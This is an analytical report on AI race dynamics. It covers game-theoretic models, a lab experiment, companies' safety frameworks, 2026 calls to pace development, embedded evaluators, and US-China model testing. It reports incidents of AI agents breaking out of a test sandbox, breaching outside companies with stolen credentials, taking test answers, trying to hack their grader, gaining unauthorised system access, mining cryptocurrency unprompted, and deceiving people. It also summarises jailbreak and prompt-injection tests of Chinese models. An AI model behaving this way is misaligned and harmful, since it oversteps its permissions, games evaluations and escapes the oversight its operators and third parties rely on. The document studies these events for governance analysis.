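| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms, resources and ability to commit | No |

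The extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closest. They assume, based on evidence about military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to how careful it expects its rival to be. In their model, however, safety still slows a state down.

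Tan's model of the Saviour's Trap, described earlier, does let a player's opinion of its rival's safety vary while everything else stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues' model can do this too, with a small change. Two teams with no enmity, µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities would normally both choose complete safety. But if each wrongly believes the other will choose a safety level of 0.5, winning becomes valuable to each team because it keeps a rival it thinks is careless from finishing first.

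The best response to that belief is a safety level of about 0.83. A team that chose complete safety would have a 12.5% chance of winning and would expect a 43.8% chance of disaster. At 0.83, its chance of winning rises to 22% and the expected chance of disaster falls to 42.6%. Both teams reason this way and choose 0.83, so the true risk is 17%, whereas it would be zero if both chose complete safety. This happens even though the teams do not hate each other and neither wants a prize for itself.

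Reliable information about safety would remove all of this risk, while information about capability would not correct the mistake. If a team's doubts were correct and its rival had chosen 0.5, knowing this would have reduced the true risk by only about one percentage point. With these numbers, wrongly suspecting a rival does far more harm than failing to notice a careless one.

The doubts have this effect only because safety lowers a team's score. If it did not, both teams would choose complete safety whatever they believed, because teams in this model, unlike real developers, can speed up only by being less safe.

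### An experiment with 340 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a race, since they do not always behave as models predict. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

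Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play more safely than those facing 60%, and both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. A player's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices. Players did respond somewhat to danger, since a group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

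The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. The researchers looked for this effect only after their predictions had failed, using 2,888 decisions by 338 players. For a player who had played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just played unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the effect was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

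The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move and not significant otherwise. Players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent were slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. The finding that risk preferences did not matter is more robust, because it held in every version of the analysis.

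The experiment is better evidence about competition than about mistrust. Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so an opponent could not hide carelessness. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, so an opponent's recklessness was a threat only because it might win them the race.

A player's first move comes closer to showing mistrust, because the player had not yet seen the opponent act. Players who began with an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to play unsafe later. They may have expected their opponent to play unsafe, or they may have wanted the higher payoff. In a survey afterwards, players reported which choice they had expected from their opponent, but the main analysis does not use their answers. In a test of mistrust, players would not see each other's moves, safe and unsafe development would be equally fast, a disaster would hurt both players,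 and some players would be told that their opponent was usually careful.

### Role-playing an AI race

Secrecy is central to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes.

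Companies in the game generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Spying was also widespread, so teams learned about each other's capabilities. Cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

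Mistrust in these games was therefore often justified, because competitors' assurances about safety were frequently false. Better information would not have reassured these players, unlike the two careful teams in the worked example above, who wrongly suspect each other. It might still have helped if it had made cheating easy to detect, since a team that expected to be caught would have had less reason to deceive.

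The evidence from the games is much less rigorous than the experiment's. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. No games were set up to compare trusting teams with suspicious ones. The players knew they were in a race and had victory conditions to meet, and a facilitator who expected races to go badly could have steered events that way. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI, which makes the choices more realistic, but many players came from groups already worried about AI risk and may have expected rivals to be reckless.

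## How does suspicion of competitors shape AI companies' safety rules and attempts to slow down?

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will put in place before they release a model with those abilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each added wording that makes some of these promises depend on what competitors do. A company that believes its rivals are careless can therefore relax some of its safeguards and still comply with its own framework.

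### What the clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework for the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark, who had argued against racing China to AGI, was among the clause's early critics, according to Fortune (2025). In a later document on new laws in California and Europe, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

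Google's current safety rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. When a model becomes capable enough to help someone do severe harm, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, as long as that security matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to do better than a careless rival. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said in February 2025 that its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

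Anthropic changed its rules the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, dates from 8 July and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

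An appendix to the policy sets out two cases in which Anthropic does promise to delay. First, if Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

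OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat uncertainty about a rival in opposite ways. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is careless, so they stay in place if it cannot tell. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. It has made no promise for cases where it cannot tell, which it expects to be common. In April it added to its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its managers.

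### How two clauses could set each other off

Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each is willing to relax its safeguards to one point above the level it believes the other has. Each also underestimates the other's safeguards by 4 points, because it hears about the other's failures but never sees the internal checks that work.

| Step | What the company believes | What it does |
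|---|---|---|
| A looks at B, whose true level is 10 | B is at 6 | A drops to 7 |
| B looks at A, whose true level is 7 | A is at 3 | B drops to 4 |
| A looks at B, whose true level is 4 | B is at 0 | A drops to 1 |

Neither company wanted weak safeguards or broke its rules. Each new level is 3 points below the last because each company underestimates the other by 3 points more than the margin by which it insists on doing better. If they underestimated each other by only 1 point, the level would not fall. If they aimed only to match each other, as in Google's test for security, any underestimate would start a decline.

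Only A's first step rests entirely on a mistake. By the time B acts, A has weakened its safeguards, so B can find real evidence for its suspicion. A would then see B weaken its own safeguards and conclude that it had been right about B all along.

OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. A company that must confirm its suspicion might discover that it was wrong. A public announcement would let B object and show its actual safeguards, although it would also prove to B that A had relaxed its own. The condition on overall risk protects less, because each company compares its change with a world in which the other has already relaxed, so each change may look small. Google has a further check on its judgement about releases, since it compares its model with public ones that anyone can test, but it cannot test how well a competitor guards its weights.

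The same dependence on rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and no more expensive to adopt. This promise can raise standards only if companies can see one another's good practices as easily as their failures.

### Why the companies say they need them

Anthropic describes the difficulty of pausing as a collective action problem, meaning one that nobody can solve alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them.

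If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its rules require it to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to persuade governments to act. If this reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when the risk from its own models is high, even if they add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

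These defences are strongest for misuse. A criminal refused by one model can turn to another, so a company may gain little safety by being the only one to refuse. The defences are much weaker for loss of control, because a competitor's badly supervised system does not make the company's own system any less dangerous. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. When a model reaches a critical level of ability in AI research, Google does not list competitors' safeguards among the reasons for accepting the risk of a release, though it still compares its security with theirs.

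Under these clauses, mistrust of rivals can lead a company to drop safeguards by reducing the burden it is willing to bear for safety. If safeguards were no burden, the company would have little reason to drop them, however careless its rivals were.

### From the Hugging Face breach to a call for slower progress

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first leading developer to do so explicitly, as Axios reported. It said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

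On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test. Nolan (2026) described the breach in Fortune, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models escaped from a closed environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. According to Axios, they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

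OpenAI had not realised what its agents were doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Competitors could not have learned about the prototype by trying OpenAI's products, because the company never meant to release it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The pause shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly, after an alarming failure of its own.

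A week later, on 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its reason was that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

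akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. The congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 when he endorsed the statement on 4 August. Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by a writer who follows the industry closely, quotes an estimate that they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

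The statement does not specify what the pressure is. A company might fear losing customers, or it might fear that a reckless competitor would take its place. The experts whom Nolan consulted stressed the danger of losing ground to "less cautious rivals". But the comments of two signatories from OpenAI fit an ordinary fear of losing as well as they fit mistrust. Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, and Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whoever accepts the most risk.

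Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Many of the signatories seem to see it as a trust dilemma, because they want the option of slowing down if others do the same. If they are right, reliable ways of checking on rivals could be enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire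 internet.

Amodei wrote that calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more useful to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
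2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

He said that incidents similar to the Hugging Face one, but milder, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if this one had happened to it. That response is unusual for a competitor. Someone inclined to assume the worst about rivals would have used the incident as proof that OpenAI was the reckless one.

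Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported two days later that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Expressing approval commits a company to very little, however, and Mowshowitz had noticed in July that Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence among the signatories.

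### What the companies had done by December

As far as outsiders could see, Anthropic had done the most. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

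In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts. It would make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. It would also limit speed so that AI systems could not entirely take over their own development, and pace the industry as a whole. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these provisions voluntarily. He also welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

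OpenAI had paused training after the breach, endorsed the July statement and kept calling for some form of pacing. The evidence for Google and Meta is weaker. Senior researchers at both companies signed the statement, but an employee's signature does not commit the employer. Most of what the companies did makes a slowdown easier to check but does not itself slow anyone down.

### How embedded evaluators are meant to answer mistrust

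An AI company cannot prove that it is careful simply by publishing more, because it chooses what to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's own long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Publishing some of the evidence would also help criminals or competitors. An evaluator inside the company can read that evidence and tell everyone else what it means. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

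Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing finished models is not enough. A dangerous model may cause harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its systems and responds to warning signs. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems, says final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in embedded evaluation, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

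The value of a clean report depends on how likely the evaluator is to notice carelessness. Suppose a rival thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the evaluator always clears careful companies. If the evaluator catches 70% of careless companies, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the company is careless from 50% to 23%, but if it catches 30%, the estimate falls only to 41%.

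In the illustration given earlier, a developer for whom safety costs nothing holds back only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will too. If careful companies hold back and careless ones hurry, the better evaluator's report leaves the rival 77% sure that the other company will hold back, which is enough to change the rival's decision. The weaker evaluator's report leaves it only 59% sure, so it hurries.

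METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how hard such reports are to produce. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to give its overall conclusions about risk, say that information was missing, and describe that information in general terms. It added that much of the removed evidence could be read in several ways, and that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

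Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy, because a report that helped rivals build AI faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the evaluators are also supposed to reassure those rivals, who cannot check the evidence and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw all the authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such close ties would normally have to step aside from an audit. A bank supervisor also has legal authority, which METR lacks. This objection applies to evaluators who depend on a company's permission, and has less force against Amodei's wish for governments to make evaluators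 compulsory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let people compare companies, which a single team inside one company cannot do. Evaluators at Anthropic may make OpenAI less suspicious of Anthropic, but they don't show Anthropic whether OpenAI is careful. They also cannot show how a company would use a decisive advantage, so they reduce doubts about a company's care far more than doubts about its intentions.

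### Is the rival an excuse?

A company's claim that it cannot slow down because of its competitors may be true, but it is also convenient. On a sceptical reading, the companies would race anyway, and the leaders now want rules that suit them. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. If everyone slowed down equally, the leading company would stay ahead. Amodei wrote that companies could pace development "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

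Rules can also favour the companies that help write them. In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large firms to discuss how the government would review new models. Nolan (2026) reported that the government was keeping the resulting rules private, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

Karpf accepts Amodei's description of a commercial race to the bottom and allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei has since asked for legislation, so the disagreement is partly about who should write and enforce the rules. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the new law, which suggests that he isn't seeking protection. The July statement also had support from senior people at Meta and at Thinking Machines, a newer company, though neither company was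 leading the race.

Others suspect that the companies' concern is sincere but that their strategy makes the race worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this draws others into both the race and the good practices. He thinks this isn't worth it if even the best practices are far from good enough. Amodei replies that setting an example does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often became interested in the same practices. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

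Anthropic's policy offers a way to test the charge that AI companies use their rivals as an excuse not to slow down. The company has promised to delay dangerous models if it is clearly in the lead. If it keeps its lead and builds a model that can automate AI research, outsiders can watch whether it stops to make its case for safety or decides that its competitors are too close. Anthropic itself judges how close they are, and much of the evidence about them is as hidden as the evidence about Anthropic. An evaluator with access to several companies could check that judgement, but so far the evaluators at Anthropic have access only to Anthropic.

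## Do American and Chinese developers really cut corners, and what does each side believe?

American AI companies worry about one another, but American politicians usually name China as the rival. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, leading American officials replied that the country had to stay ahead of China. Chinese officials and commentators saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Neither side said much about how carefully the other's laboratories work.

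### What each side said about a slowdown

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called critics of AI "very negative forces" who warned of things that would not happen, though he favoured "guardrails". House Speaker Mike Johnson said losing the lead would be a "national security threat". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, repeats these remarks from Reuters and Axios.

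Two days later Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they build, but he too stressed staying ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both statements.

In these remarks, none of the three accused Chinese laboratories of carelessness. They feared the consequences of a Chinese lead, or simply wanted America to win. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Evidence of better safety in Chinese laboratories would not ease the fear of a Chinese lead.

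Chinese commentators also doubted American intentions. The experts Qi interviewed argued that both the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one wanted to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

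Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes this case most fully. Like Karpf, it links Amodei's essay to Anthropic's share sale, because a day earlier, news had come out that the company hoped to raise $100 billion. It also points to Anthropic's enormous contracts for computing power. One analyst described the slowdown as a way "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar accusation, so the suspicion also exists in the US.

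Some of this evidence is strong, since Amodei openly wants democracies to keep their lead and asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same essay. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Global Times cites the release of GPT-6 Astra as a sign of hypocrisy, but OpenAI released it before Amodei's essay. ABC News also reports that Altman scaled back OpenAI's development in September, which counts against Ma's prediction.

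The claim that both American positions amount to containment is harder to test. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both taken as proof of hostility, nothing an American says about the pace of AI can count against the claim. A Chinese observer could follow Jervis's advice to decide beforehand what evidence would change one's mind. For example, the observer could decide to consider an American company sincere if it delayed its own best model while China caught up.

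None of this shows what AI researchers in the two countries think of each other's safety work. Global Times, a party newspaper, chose whom to quote, and most of those people study trade, policy or the technology business. The American officials were talking to voters. The only judgement on safety from a specialist in China came from a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and it was about a Chinese company.

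### What testers found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has tested several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

CAISI estimated how far GLM-5.2 was behind by fitting a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. CAISI assumed that an AI model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model that was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with older American models and put it four to seven months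 behind, depending on the kind of hacking test.

These estimates matter to the argument over a slowdown because a six-month American pause could use up the whole American lead if China kept going at full speed. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

CAISI then tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software step by step, with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

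CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could take control of the model. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks designed for it better than other open-weight models did, but less well than the American models.

The setup favoured the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested them as customers use them, with the companies' filters running, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. The GLM-5.2 test fairly represents what a criminal who downloads the model would face, but it may understate the protection in Z.ai's online service.

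Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. In the same report, the Concordia AI researcher said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor its work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

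Those protections did not hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Anthropic's own protected models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out simulated attacks on computer networks, and it refused none of them. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of 13 at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

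### Who measured, and what they stood to gain

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants the American government to do more to slow Chinese developers, so it gains if people think Chinese models are dangerous. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the centre to work with leading American developers. An earlier CAISI report compared the Chinese company DeepSeek with American firms on price and popularity as well as security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Price and popularity matter in a trade contest but don't measure safety.

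The main finding about Z.ai still looks solid, because three testers with different interests reached it by different methods. CAISI's report also includes results that favour Z.ai, which makes its criticism easier to believe. Z.ai has reasons to appear careful, since it sold shares in Hong Kong in January and plans to do so in Shanghai.

At least one Chinese model has proved less dangerous than feared. British and American testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best American models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. But the tests measure skill, so a weak model from a careless laboratory would get the same result.

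### Weak safeguards and careless development

Weak safeguards in an open model do not prove that its developer was careless, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it until it stops refusing. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Chinese companies release their weights largely because customers like models that are cheap and easy to adapt. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that open models also help people who defend computer systems.

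The delay of GLM-5.3 shows that Z.ai saw the danger, tested for it and released the model anyway. The release may have been a poor decision, or one Z.ai would defend by pointing to the benefits, but a competitor who calls it negligence is guessing at what happened inside the company.

None of the tests above examined whether development was careless, meaning that a company failed to contain a system during training, monitor what it did inside the company or act on warning signs. Other studies give some idea of how the systems behave. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 200 documents that found at least 20 studies of Chinese-powered agents deceiving people, hiding failures or trying to get round restrictions.

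*跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes a March experiment in which researchers from Chinese universities and the security company 360 made AI agents compete for simulated contracts. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim about their abilities in 84% to 88% of the tests. Agents running on American models behaved similarly.

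Newtalk also describes ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Without being told to, it connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security systems detected and blocked it.

The most serious known containment failures have involved American developers. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said on 9 September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times during hacking tests. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in another case a mistake by Irregular let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. AsiaOne found no evidence that Chinese agents had escaped their operators' control.

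That contrast does not show that Chinese laboratories contain their agents better, because American companies have stronger models, run more demanding tests and have published their accidents. The public record would look much as it does now if laboratories in both countries had ten such incidents each and only the American ones reported theirs.

| Suspicion | Verdict on this evidence |
|---|---|
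| Z.ai's models are easy for criminals to misuse | Accurate: CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all found serious gaps |
| DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models are easy to misuse | Probably accurate for downloaded copies: CAISI found that they answered even more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 |
| Chinese agents are more deceptive than American ones | Exaggerated: the simulated bidding found similar behaviour |
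| Chinese laboratories contain their systems badly during development | Untestable so far |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have failed to contain agents during tests | Accurate, as both companies admit |
| American companies want a slowdown to protect their lead | Partly accurate for Anthropic, whose chief executive says that democracies must keep it. Outsiders cannot test whether safety is a pretext |

The only American models in CAISI's safeguard tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a Chinese observer can learn nothing from the results about Google, Meta or xAI.

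The best-supported American suspicion is only a limited reason to hurry. Building a more powerful model faster does not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have downloaded it. But a lead can benefit defenders if the leader uses it to help them. After announcing its hacking model Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before comparable open models appeared.

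### From Washington to Shenzhen

A Jewish World Review column published before the Washington summit noted that official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years. It argued that the aim should be for each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions, without having to trust the other, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse.

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping began meeting in Washington on 24 September, and Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should be "always under human control". The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The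 Chinese statement confirmed the channel and the dialogue but was a single page with few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

Bessent had worked on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. A few days earlier he had insisted that America stay ahead of China, so he evidently wanted both to win and to have a way to handle accidents. Sarah Kreps, who had written about the risks of the period before AGI, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a competitive tool to take aggressive joint action.

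If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick call through an incident channel could correct them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, recommends reporting incidents within about 72 hours, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. A call also wouldn't reveal how a laboratory trains its models.

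Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 19th, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI. Xi may be sincere, but his position also suits China, which is slightly behind, because common rules would bind the leading country most. Similarly, a slowdown that preserved the American lead would suit Anthropic.

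### Could a pact work without trust?

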